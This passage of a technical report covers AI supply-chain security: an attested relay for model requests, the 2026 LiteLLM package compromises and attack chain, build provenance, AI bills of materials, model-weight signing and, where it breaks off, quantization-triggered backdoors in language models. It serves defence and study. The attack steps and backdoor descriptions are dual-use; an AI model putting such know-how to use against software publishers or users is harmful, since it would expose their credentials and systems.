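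The protection adds little delay to a model call, which takes about a second. For a small request, the relay adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same relay code running as an ordinary program. The delay grows with the size of the request, reaching 183 milliseconds at 4 megabytes, because the machine has to encrypt and copy every byte. Opening a verified session adds a one-time delay of 12 milliseconds. In tests with OpenAI, OpenRouter and Google's Gemini, all 100 requests to each service succeeded.

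### Why the client needs the source code

A measurement is only a digest of the code, so the client also has to know what that code does. If the client took the expected value from the operator's website, a matching quote would prove only that the relay runs the code the operator chose, which might copy every prompt.

An operator could publish clean source and load something else, so the client must be able to build the published source into the same image and get the same measurement. Ordinary builds often produce different images from the same source because they record details such as the build time. A reproducible build removes these differences. The transparency log also makes it hard for an operator to show one client a version that it hides from the rest.

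Somebody then has to read the code, so Xie and colleagues kept the protected relay short, at 851 lines in five files. By a broader count applied to both systems, it has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway that runs in a TEE. To test whether a client could leave the reading to a coding agent, the researchers planted ten violations of the relay's rules in the code and asked two agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither reported a violation in the clean version.

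This evidence is encouraging but modest, because the sample was small, the researchers planted the violations themselves, and a malicious operator would work harder to hide one. The 851 lines also leave out the underlying toolkit, base image and build tools, which Xie and colleagues expect the community to audit once for everyone. An agent that reaches its model through the relay should not do the auditing, because an unaudited relay could alter the verdict.

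### What the proof leaves open

AEGIS assumes that the provider and the model are honest. It can show that a request for GPT-6 Astra left the relay unchanged, but not that Astra answered it. If the model produces a harmful tool call, AEGIS delivers it unchanged. The proof also covers only one relay. OpenRouter, one of the three services in the tests, is itself a relay, so a request sent there arrives as plaintext at a second intermediary that the quote does not cover. Xie and colleagues suggest that a protected relay could require a quote from the next one, but their prototype does not do this.

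The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, and earlier research has reconstructed parts of streamed answers from such traces. AEGIS does not yet pad messages to hide their sizes. Billing stays on the host, so a quote does not protect customers from the inflated token counts that Wu and colleagues found. The scheme also depends on secure hardware, and Xie and colleagues leave physical and side-channel attacks out of scope.

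The protection removes some useful gateway functions, because a host that cannot read requests cannot mask personal data, filter prompts or translate between providers' formats. An operator could move those functions into the TEE, but there would be more code to audit and the guarantee would be weaker. If the protected code rewrites requests, a matching measurement proves that the rewriting program ran, but it no longer proves that the customer's words reached the provider unchanged.

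AEGIS also depends on operators choosing to install it. An honest operator can use it to stand out from competitors, but a dishonest one has no reason to install it. Customers therefore benefit only if they refuse to send requests to a relay that cannot produce a valid quote.

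## The LiteLLM compromise and the attestation of third-party software

A company can avoid third-party relays by running a gateway on its own machines, but it still depends on the people who write the gateway and on every tool they use. Attackers published malicious versions of the self-hosted gateway LiteLLM twice in 2026. In March they stole the token that LiteLLM used to upload its software. In October an attacker took control of its release pipeline, the automated jobs that build, sign and publish each version. A signed record of how LiteLLM built its software could have exposed the March attack, but such a record protects much less when the attacker controls the build.

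### From the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy is an open-source tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities, and many developers run it automatically on every build. According to Akamai (2026), attackers exploited a misconfigured job in Trivy's GitHub project to steal an access token, and used it three weeks later, on 19 March, to release a poisoned version of Trivy, 0.69.4. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that they also took over 75 of the 76 version tags of the component that runs Trivy on GitHub. A tag is a movable label for a version of the code, so a project that requested an old, trusted version by its tag could receive the malicious one.

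LiteLLM's pipeline installed the newest version of the Trivy scanner on every run. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the pipeline neither fixed the version nor checked a digest, so it ran the poisoned scanner automatically. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that this exposed an API token for PyPI, the public index from which most Python users download packages.

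At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) concludes from initial evidence that they sent the files straight to PyPI, bypassing the company's build system. The source code on GitHub was clean. Both versions contained code that searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), database passwords and any secrets in environment variables. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to an address the attackers controlled.

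In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway's own server program. Version 1.82.8 added a file called litellm_init.pth. Python reads .pth files every time it starts, so the malware ran even if nobody used LiteLLM.

A mistake in that file exposed the attack. The malware started a new Python process, which read the file and started another, until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how this happened to Callum McMahon, who traced the problem to the newly installed package. McMahon worked through the evidence with Claude, and *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) quotes the decisive step. A fresh download from PyPI, opened in an isolated container, contained the same file, which ruled out a fault on McMahon's own machine.

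McMahon's company, FutureSearch, reported the package to PyPI. At 12:30 UTC it updated its write-up, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), to add that 1.82.7 was also malicious. By 13:03 somebody using the owner's account had closed the public discussion on GitHub as "not planned", and hundreds of bots were flooding it with messages.

Reports conflict on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, and its founders repeat that figure in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). An NHS Digital (2026) alert to British health organisations puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, which would mean the packages were available for three hours. LiteLLM's figure is better sourced, because the company dealt with PyPI directly, but it is approximate. Anyone looking for affected machines should use a longer window,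 and LiteLLM tells users to check all installations made before 16:00 UTC.

The damage was large even if the shorter figure is right. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce.

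### Why the gateway's controls could not reveal the attack

A gateway is an attractive target because it holds keys for many model providers. LiteLLM's controls act only on requests to models. The malware sent the stolen data in a separate web request that did not pass through the gateway, so these controls could not block it and the gateway would not normally log it.

Even a complete log would have been weak evidence, since malicious code inside the gateway could change what the gateway records. A firewall elsewhere on the network had a better chance of detecting the connection. But the destination, models.litellm.cloud, looked harmless, and it differs from the address of LiteLLM's real model catalogue only in its ending.

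### What build provenance records

Build provenance is a signed record of which source code went into a package and which system built it. Developers usually write it as an in-toto statement, a format from an open-source project for securing software supply chains. The statement has the subject and predicate described earlier, plus a field that identifies the type of claim so that software can read it. Here is a simplified example for an imagined Python package from Heron's developer, again with stand-in digests:

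```
subject:         heron_tools-2.1.whl      digest 2cf24dba...
predicate type:  SLSA build provenance
predicate:
    source       github.com/heron/heron-tools
    commit       185f8db3...
    workflow     release.yml
    builder      GitHub's hosted build service
signature:       the build service
```

SLSA defines three levels of assurance for builds, above a level 0 that requires nothing:

| Level | Requirement | What a forger would need |
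|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer supplies provenance, which may be unsigned | The ability to edit a text file |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | A deliberate attack on the build or the service |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | A serious flaw in the service itself |

The March attack shows why level 3 matters. Builds run third-party tools, and LiteLLM's included a compromised scanner. If such a tool could reach the signing key, it could sign false provenance.

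PyPI has accepted attestations since November 2024. They build on trusted publishing, which replaces the stored upload token. A project's maintainers register with PyPI the repository and workflow (the file that defines an automated job) that may publish its packages. When that workflow runs, the build service issues it a short-lived proof of identity, which PyPI exchanges for an upload token that expires within minutes. The workflow can also use its identity to sign an attestation containing the package file's name and digest. PyPI checks that the signer matches the registered publisher, then makes the attestation available beside the file.

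A client still has to check the attestation. When PyPI introduced attestations, pip, the standard installer, did not check them, so users who wanted that protection had to run a separate tool and decide which publisher to expect.

### Would attestations have stopped the March versions?

LiteLLM probably published no package attestations before the attack. Its *Security Update* mentions none, and its pipeline stored the kind of token that trusted publishing makes unnecessary. According to *LiteLLM*, a report in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, the company adopted trusted publishing only after March. It began signing its container images in version 1.83.0, the first release after the attack. These images are packaged copies of the gateway with everything it needs to run.

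A client that accepted only attested packages would therefore have refused 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. But it would also have refused every genuine version, so no LiteLLM user could have kept such a rule.

If LiteLLM had attested its earlier releases, the rule would have been practical and probably effective. The attackers had a token that let them upload files, but not the identity of LiteLLM's release workflow, so their packages would have lacked a valid attestation. They might still have got round this, because their scanner ran inside LiteLLM's pipeline and could have requested the short-lived identity if it had run in a job that was allowed to publish. Trusted publishing therefore works best when the publishing job does nothing else and runs no outside tools. LiteLLM's new pipeline separates publishing from the other stages. Telnyx, whose Python package the same group compromised that month,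 also moved to trusted publishing.

Simpler precautions would also have worked. LiteLLM's official container image escaped the March attack because its build pinned its dependencies to exact versions. But comparing the file with the digest on PyPI would not have protected a user who upgraded that morning. The two would have matched, because PyPI computed the digest from the malicious upload.

### A malicious release from the genuine pipeline

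By October LiteLLM had a private release repository, signed images and an approval step tied to one device in its office. On 21 October its pipeline nevertheless published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, set out what happened:

1. On 27 May, a LiteLLM configuration file went into a public repository with the master key to an internal system for coding agents. Staff removed the file quickly but never revoked the key.
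2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter that system and took a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation.
3. With the owner's access, the attacker ran jobs that copied out more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to get a change to the release repository approved in the normal way and failed. They then used the owner's token to switch off the repository's restrictions, and pointed the pipeline at source code of their own.
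5. They started the release as one engineer and approved it as another.

The last step did not require the office device because LiteLLM had relaxed that rule a few days earlier to publish bug fixes faster. Jensen and Wang point out that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

The package stayed on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and the container images were available until 14:20. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Anyone who checked the image's signature would have found it valid.

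The provenance did contain one clue, a wrong repository name. Help Net Security reports that build records for the container image gave the source as Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm. A program that compared the two names would have rejected the image, but a person could easily miss the hyphen. A PyPI attestation might not reveal such a mismatch, because it identifies the repository whose workflow published the file. LiteLLM publishes from its private release repository, so the attestation would name that repository correctly even if the workflow had fetched its code from somewhere else.

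The table compares the checks a client might have made. The third and fourth rows assume that LiteLLM was publishing provenance for its genuine packages in March, which it probably was not.

| Check | March versions | October version |
|---|---|---|
| The file matches the digest on PyPI | Pass | Pass |
| The client has already approved this exact version | Fail | Fail |
| LiteLLM's release pipeline signed it | Fail | Pass |
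| The provenance names the expected source repository | Fail | Fail for the container image |
| The contents match the official source code | Fail | Fail |

Comparing the package with the official source would have worked both times, because the attackers never put their malware in the real repository. It is also the most laborious check, because somebody has to rebuild the package independently, and the October release came as seven different builds for macOS, Linux and Windows. It may not work next time. The October attacker had full control of LiteLLM's repositories and could have added the malware to the official source. The provenance would then have been correct in every field, and a rebuild would have reproduced the malicious package.

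Even level 3 provenance would not have prevented this, because GitHub's build service was following instructions from an apparently authorised user. Newer versions of SLSA include a separate track for source code, whose highest level requires two people to review each change. That addresses the right weakness, but one attacker with several people's tokens can supply both reviews.

In November LiteLLM stopped signing its images with a stored key and began using short-lived identities. This makes a signing key harder to steal, but the October attacker could get a valid signature just by starting the pipeline.

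### What an AI-BOM lists

When news of a malicious version breaks, a company needs to know which of its systems contain it. An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and services in an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, or SBOM, which companies already use for ordinary programs. A few lines from one for the insurance assistant built on Heron might read:

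| Type | Name | Version or digest | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | agent-framework | 3.4 | claims assistant |
| Software | litellm | 1.82.8 | agent-framework |
| Model | heron-claims-4bit | 2cf24dba... | claims assistant |
| Dataset | claims-examples | November 2025 | heron-claims-4bit |
| Service | outside model provider | model name only | claims assistant |

The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX has covered models and datasets since 2023, and its entry for a model can include the architecture, training data, test results and known limitations. SPDX added profiles for models and datasets in 2024. It can link a model to the datasets used to train and test it, and describe how the data was collected.

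The US government's 2021 minimum for an ordinary SBOM includes each component's supplier, name, version, other identifiers and dependencies, as well as the list's author and the time it was written. In August 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a draft that would add several fields, including a digest of each component. The digest would be valuable because a name and version cannot distinguish a genuine file from a replacement published under the same label. CISA and its G7 partners followed in 2026 with guidance on AI-BOMs.

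### Searching for affected systems

Python's public advisory database published a notice about the March attack the same day, and Openwall (2026) circulated it the next day. The notice, PYSEC-2026-2, identifies the affected package in machine-readable form. A company with an AI-BOM for every system could check the notice against all of them in minutes. In the example above, the search would find LiteLLM even though the assistant's developers never chose it and may not know that their agent framework uses it. LiteLLM warned in March that many people might have received the malicious version this way.

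Companies without such lists had to examine their machines and build logs, and LiteLLM published scripts to help them. It first suggested running "pip show litellm" on each machine. But pip is a Python program, so on a machine with version 1.82.8 this command would have started the malware again. After the October attack, LiteLLM advised users not to run pip until they had deleted the malicious files. Companies can consult a list stored elsewhere without running anything on the infected machine.

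The list has to describe what the company installed. If a developer generated the AI-BOM from a line reading "litellm, version 1.80 or later", it would not show whether a build on the morning of 24 March had installed 1.82.6 or 1.82.8. A list made the week before would show the older version, so the system would wrongly appear unaffected. The build system therefore needs to produce a new list for every build, from the files it has just installed.

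Finding LiteLLM 1.82.8 on a list is a good reason to investigate, but its absence is less informative if the list is incomplete, and many lists leave out build tools. The scanner Trivy was not part of the finished gateway, so an ordinary list of LiteLLM's components would not have linked the two, even after the news about Trivy broke on 19 March.

A reader of an unsigned list also cannot tell who wrote it or whether somebody has since deleted a line. The in-toto format can fix this by carrying a CycloneDX or SPDX list as its predicate, tied to the digest of the finished system. The signature then shows who vouched for the list and for which build, but the signer may still have missed a component. In October, an accurate, signed list would have recorded LiteLLM 1.107.0 with the digest of the malicious file, and nothing in it would have looked wrong until somebody discovered the attack.

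## OpenSSF Model Signing: what a signature on model weights proves

A suspicious user could have compared LiteLLM's malicious packages with the official source code. But a weights file has no readable source, so anyone who downloads a model relies more on proof that the publisher released exactly these files. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard format for that proof, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer announced the first stable signing software in April 2025, in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*.

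### From four files to one signature

Suppose that Heron's developer publishes the model as four files. A configuration file describes the shape of the network, a tokenizer file contains the rules for splitting text into tokens, and two files hold the weights. The signing software then does the following:

1. It computes a digest of every file.
2. It lists each file's path and digest in a manifest.
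3. It writes the manifest as an in-toto statement, the format that build provenance also uses, and signs it. The statement and signature go into a simple container called a DSSE envelope.
4. It stores the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, together with whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. Sigstore is an open-source project that provides tools and services for signing software.

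The result is one small file, usually called model.sig, which travels beside the model. Here are its contents in simplified form, with stand-in digests:

```
files:         config.json              9f86d081...
               tokenizer.json           ba7816bf...
               weights-1.safetensors    2cf24dba...
               weights-2.safetensors    185f8db3...
claim type:    model signature, version 1.0
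signature:     covers everything above
certificate:   releases@heron.example
log proof:     entry number and time
```

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) explains that keeping the signature in a separate file leaves the model unchanged, so the method works for any model format.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signature over the whole list of file digests rather than a separate signature for each file. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine last year's tokenizer with this year's weights, and every file would still pass verification. Keeping a separate digest for each file in the list lets software compute several at once, and a user who needs only some of the files can check just those.

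The signed list of files has to include everything that affects how the model runs. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that signing only the weights leaves templates and metadata open to later changes, and that signing and checking the whole release closes this gap.

An OMS signature currently shows that the signer approved these four files, but not how the model was trained. The format has room for more information, but Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the guide to the company's preview version of the software, still describes signed model cards (the developer's description of a model) as a future use.

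### Keys, certificates and login identities

OMS lets the publisher sign in one of three ways. With a long-lived key, the publisher keeps a private key for years and gives users the matching public key. With a certificate, an authority such as the company's own security department confirms that a key belongs to a named person or organisation, so users need to know only the authority and the name.

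The third method uses Sigstore, so the publisher has no key to store. The signer logs in with an ordinary account, such as a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the login and issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. The software records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log, so users can check the signature years after the certificate expires. An automated training or release job can sign models the same way under its own identity.

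| Method | What the user must know beforehand | What a forger must steal | How the publisher could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The publisher's public key | The private key | By coming across a forged signature |
| Certificate | The authority and the expected name | The private key, while the certificate is valid | By coming across a forged signature |
| Short-lived certificate | The login identity and the login service | Access to the account or the automated job | By watching the public log |

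Google recommends the short-lived certificate because the average developer doesn't want to look after keys and replace them after a theft. That is a good reason for small teams, but a large company may prefer to keep a long-lived key in a hardware device, which OMS also supports, because signing then doesn't depend on an outside login service.

An unexpected log entry under Heron's identity would reveal a forgery, but only if Heron's developer looks for it. Red Hat's guide tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity and adds that Sigstore is still developing a tool to do this.

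### Deciding whose signature to expect

To verify a model, the software checks that the signature is valid, recomputes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with the signed list. The user first has to decide whose signature the model should have, because anyone can sign any model and a valid signature from an unknown person proves very little.

Users can easily skip deciding which key to trust. Sharma warns in *QKnot*, a student research project that includes an OMS-compatible signing tool, that the tool's basic check takes the key from the signature file itself. If an attacker changes the weights and signs them again with a new key, the check still passes. A user can prevent this by telling the tool which key to expect.

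The OMS software is stricter: it requires the user to name an identity and a login service before it checks a Sigstore signature. Red Hat explains that verification, unlike signing, has "no sensible defaults". But a hurried user may copy the identity from the web page that offers the model. If an attacker wrote that page, it will list the attacker's identity, and the check will pass.

The user should therefore get the expected identity from somewhere the attacker is unlikely to control, such as the publisher's own website. For the company's Granite models, IBM's *Signature verification* lists an IBM email address as the expected signer and requires IBM's own login service to have confirmed it. The login service matters because an email address is only as trustworthy as the service that checked who was using it.

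For an automated job, the identity is typically the name of a repository and the workflow file in it. A user should check the whole name, since an attacker can easily create a repository whose name differs by one hyphen, as in LiteLLM's October release.

### Seven tests of the signed model

Suppose that a user downloads Heron and expects a signature from releases@heron.example. The table shows what happens in seven situations.

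| Situation | Does verification fail? |
|---|---|
| Somebody changes one weight file | Yes, because its digest no longer matches |
| Somebody deletes the tokenizer file | Yes, because a listed file is missing |
| Somebody adds a fifth file | Yes, unless the user told the software to ignore that location |
| A stranger uploads an altered copy under a similar name | Yes, if the user insists on Heron's identity |
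| A thief signs an altered model with Heron's identity | No |
| The hub supplies an old version that Heron signed | No |
| Heron's developer signs a harmful model | No |

An added file matters because it could be a program that runs when the model loads. Some exceptions are reasonable, such as the two items IBM's instructions ignore, which the version-control program git uses for its own records. A broader exception would give an attacker somewhere to hide a file. Sharma's demonstration includes an attack that adds unsigned files to an excluded folder.

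A stranger might upload Heron under a similar name. If they alter the weights but keep the original signature, the digests won't match. If they sign the altered files themselves, the signer's identity won't match the developer's. If they supply no signature, the user is protected only if they refuse unsigned copies. An exact copy with the original signature will pass, and its files are genuine, but the signature doesn't cover the name and description on the hub's page, so the stranger could describe a general model as one that Heron's developer had tested for medical use.

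The stranger could also throw away Heron's signature, sign the unchanged files and claim to have trained the model. CoSAI lists protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing, because nobody can pass off a model as Heron's if Heron signs all its models. But signing doesn't stop the stranger from passing off Heron's model as their own, since a signature proves only that the signer approved the files, not that they made them. An earlier log entry from Heron would be useful evidence in a dispute, but it wouldn't invalidate the stranger's signature.

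Short-lived certificates do not stop a thief who has taken over the login account of Heron's developer, because Sigstore will issue the thief a genuine certificate. Forged models will pass every user's check until the developer notices and tells users which digests to reject. The developer can find those digests in the public log, which records the digest and time of each forgery.

An old version of a model still passes verification because its signature never stops being valid. This helps someone reproduce last year's results, but it also lets a malicious hub keep supplying a version with a known flaw. To prevent this, users need to know which version is current. They could record the digest of the release they want, or the publisher could sign a dated list of current releases.

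A recorded digest does not show that the file was ever the right one, as Nesbitt points out in *Signing is for the bad days* (2026), so it cannot replace the signature. A careful user would check the signature when first approving a model and compare the digest every time after that.

In the last case, the publisher may not know that the model is harmful. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) mentions an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends and again on publication, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed in between. This would reveal an insider's edits to the finished weights, but not interference with the training itself.

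### The claimant model

CoSAI recommends thinking about all such evidence in terms of a claimant model, in which trust attaches to whoever makes a claim. (The "model" here is a way of reasoning, not an AI model.) It distinguishes three kinds of claim:

- **Integrity:** this model has this digest.
- **Provenance:** this process produced the model from these inputs.
- **Property:** the model has some other characteristic, such as a certain score on a benchmark.

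Each claim comes with the identity of the person or system making it. The user decides whether to trust that identity before checking the signature. An OMS signature on its own is an integrity claim.

This approach lets different parties vouch for different claims about a model. An insurer might trust Heron's developer to say which files belong to the release, but want an outside laboratory to sign the test results. Both claims can refer to the same digest, so the insurer can check that the model it installs is the one the laboratory tested.

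If a signed claim turns out to be false, the user can reduce their trust in whoever made it. The signer can't plausibly blame somebody else, unless a thief used their identity. The signature also simplifies incident response, since a company can remove one identity from its list of trusted signers and then look for every model that relied on it.

The penalty depends on someone discovering the falsehood and on the claimant having something to lose. An anonymous uploader, like the operator of a shadow API, can start again under a new name.

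CoSAI also argues that signing forces attackers to compromise several parties, such as the system that produces the model and the one that signs the claim. This is true only if the two systems are separate, and in LiteLLM's release pipeline they were not.

### Why a publisher's signature still works on a compromised hub

Attackers who take over a model hub can usually change the files, the descriptions and any badges. But they cannot produce a signature from Heron's developer, because the hub has neither the developer's private key nor access to their login account. A user who expects that signature will therefore notice any change to the files.

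A signature from the hub gives weaker protection. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes the same difference for software packages. A registry's signature protects users from a tampered copy on another server, but the registry gives the same signature to releases that attackers upload with a stolen token, as they did with LiteLLM in March.

Hugging Face's older system shows why users need to be able to check signatures themselves. It lets uploaders sign their changes with a personal key and marks those changes as verified. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the study had to rely on the website to identify valid signatures. An attacker who controlled such a website could display the verified mark beside any file.

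Signing protects users from a model altered by a compromised hub only if they reject unsigned models, because the hub can delete the signature. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates this risk is therefore too strong. The hub can also supply an old signed version or withhold a new one that fixes a flaw.

The protection is also weaker if the hub confirms the signer's identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial in which Google's hub Kaggle signs each model automatically during upload, under the uploader's Kaggle identity. This makes signing effortless, which is probably necessary if most people are to do it. But an attacker who fully controlled such a hub could presumably log in as any user and obtain genuine certificates in that user's name. The log would record the forged signatures, but they would still pass users' checks.

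Reused names cause a similar problem. Gan and Ghodsi cite earlier research on datasets that consist of links to other websites. If one of those sites' domain names expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the data for everyone who follows the old link. The same could happen on any hub that lets a stranger take over an abandoned account name, since many programs download models by account and model name. A signature tied only to the account name might not expose the change of owner. One tied to the old publisher's key would, as would one tied to their email address, unless the email's domain has expired too.

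### Signed model files can still run harmful code

Some models come with their own Python code, often because their design is too new for the standard software to load. The user's computer runs this code when it loads the model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) counted 36,697 such models among 2,107,935 on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. Most of them generate text. Growth was especially fast around the release of DeepSeek-R1, a popular open-weight model, when users created 3,405 in one month.

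An OMS signature covers these programs like any other file, so verification fails if somebody changes the code after the publisher signs it. Code that was already malicious when it was signed passes verification and runs, whether the publisher wrote it or copied it from somebody else without reading it. The same is true of files in the unsafe pickle format.

A scanner searches model files for dangerous instructions regardless of who published them, so it may catch malicious code from a trusted publisher. But it can miss such code, and it cannot tell whether harmless-looking weights are the ones the publisher released. Neither scanning nor signature verification reliably finds a backdoor in the weights.

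A company can scan a model once, record its digests and later confirm that it is loading the files it scanned. A scanning service could publish its result as a signed property claim about a particular digest, so that other users don't have to repeat the scan. CoSAI also suggests that companies set rules that apply regardless of the signature, such as refusing every model in pickle format.

### Who signs models in late 2026

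NVIDIA is the clearest adopter. According to CoSAI, every NVIDIA model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has come with an OMS signature. NVIDIA had an easier task than most hubs because it was signing its own models in its own catalogue. Users don't necessarily check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reported in July that verification on the machines that run the models was still a manual step.

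OpenSSF's case study supports the claim that Kaggle tried out automatic signing, but not that Kaggle signs models routinely. The study first says that its partners integrated OMS into Kaggle, but then describes a prototype and an experiment, and it gives no count of signed models.

For Hugging Face there is a measured rate. In July 2026 Sharma looked for signature files in the 10,000 most downloaded model repositories and in a random 10,000 of the rest, and did the same for two software registries:

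| Registry | Signed, 10,000 most downloaded | Signed, random 10,000 of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (models) | 0.39% | 0.10% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | 23.15% | 8.74% |
| npm (JavaScript packages) | 25.40% | 3.63% |

That is about 39 of the most popular models and 10 of the others. Sharma estimates a rate of 0.101% for all of Hugging Face, or roughly 3,000 of its 2.9 million repositories, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1,100 to 4,800. The audit is a student project that has not been peer reviewed. It checked only for signature files and did not download the weights, so it does not show how many of the signatures would pass verification. Even so, these weaknesses cannot easily explain such a large gap between models and software packages.

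Signing was already rare before OMS existed. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. It counted personal signatures on changes instead of signature files, so the two rates do not show whether signing has become more or less common.

Package registries probably do better because signing happens automatically for many of their users. A developer who adopts trusted publishing on PyPI can get an attestation with little extra effort, while most people who publish a model have to install and run a separate tool. The model-signing tools are also young. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still classed the main software as an alpha release in October 2025, Red Hat offers its version only as a preview, and IBM calls its signatures experimental.

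So few models on Hugging Face are signed that a company that refused all unsigned models could hardly use the site. It could instead require signatures from publishers known to sign their models, such as NVIDIA. For other models, it could inspect and scan a copy, sign that copy with its own key, and allow its machines to run only models with that signature. This would protect the company from changes made after the inspection, but it would not prove who made the model.

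### Checking weights as they load

The best time to check a signature is immediately before the model runs, because somebody could alter the files at any point before then. Maruseac and colleagues recommend checking every time somebody uses the model, including to build another model. Speed is an obstacle in practice because the computer has to read every byte of the weights to compute their digests, though signing the short list of digests takes a fraction of a second.

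Verification time depends heavily on the machine. In Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, a server with 48 virtual processors verified a 14-gigabyte model in about 2 seconds, while a small machine with two took about 2 minutes. The server was faster largely because the software splits large files into one-gigabyte pieces and processes many at once. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) puts the time for a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor at several minutes. A company that starts new copies of a model whenever demand rises may not want to wait that long each time.

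Such a check also cannot detect changes made after it finishes. The main processor checks the weights before the computer copies them to the graphics processor (GPU), which runs the model. An attacker who can alter the weights between these steps can make the GPU run different weights from the ones that passed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, moves the check to the GPU. An ordinary digest has to process a file from beginning to end, which wastes a GPU's ability to do thousands of calculations at once. One of Sentry's methods is a Merkle tree, which works as follows:

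1. The GPU splits the weights into blocks and computes a digest of each block independently.
2. It joins the digests in pairs and computes a digest of each pair.
3. It repeats this until one digest remains, which changes if any block changes.

In its best result, Sentry checked models 269 times as fast as a version that ran on the CPU. The publisher also has to use Sentry to sign the model, because a Merkle tree gives a different digest from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same weights.

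Companies that run models on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers, have a simpler option. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that checks a model's signature before the program that uses it can start. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery*, the add-on acts only on programs the company has labelled for checking, so if the company forgets to label a program, the add-on won't check its model's signature.

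All of these checks protect whoever runs the machine, and they assume that person wants them to work. Sentry's design assumes that the user's verification software is secure. A customer who reaches Heron through a provider cannot see whether the provider checked anything before loading the weights. Spoczynski and Melara want the hardware to sign evidence of the check, but their paper lists this as a future capability dependent on new Intel technology.

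## Quantized models: when the signed file is not the file that runs

A signature on Heron's weights protects a user who loads exactly those files. People who run a model on their own computer usually load a quantized version, often made by someone other than the developer. Many of these files are in GGUF, the format of llama.cpp, an open-source program that converts and runs models. A quantized file fails a check against the developer's signature even when the conversion was honest, because any conversion changes the digest.

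### Quantizing one block of weights

A 4-bit code can take only 16 values, so a converter cannot store a weight like 0.31 directly. It splits the weights into blocks, picks a scale for each block, and records how many steps of that size come closest to each weight. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, give the basic rule, which amounts to this:

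```
code            = round(weight / scale)
restored weight = scale × code
```

Here are four weights under two possible scales:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.31 | −0.12 | 0.07 | −0.26 |
| Code at scale 0.05 | 6 | −2 | 1 | −5 |
| Restored weight | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Code at scale 0.06 | 5 | −2 | 1 | −4 |
| Restored weight | 0.30 | −0.12 | 0.06 | −0.24 |

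The converter searches for the scale with the smallest total squared error. The total is 0.0010 at a scale of 0.05 and 0.0006 at 0.06, so it would choose 0.06. But some weights affect the model's answers more than others. If the fourth weight's squared error counts ten times as much as the rest, the total becomes 0.0019 at 0.05 and 0.0042 at 0.06, and the converter would choose 0.05.

Q4_K, a common 4-bit format, uses blocks of 32 weights, gives each block an offset as well as a scale, and packs eight blocks together. Modular's *block_Q4_K* gives the layout of such a group: 4 bytes for two shared values, 12 bytes for the blocks' scales and offsets, and 128 bytes for the codes. The group's 256 weights therefore take up 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits each, compared with 512 bytes at 16 bits each.

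### What determines the converted file

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, divide the inputs of a conversion into five kinds:

| Input | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Weights | The full-precision file that goes into the converter |
| Recipe | The format of each tensor (a table of weights inside the model) |
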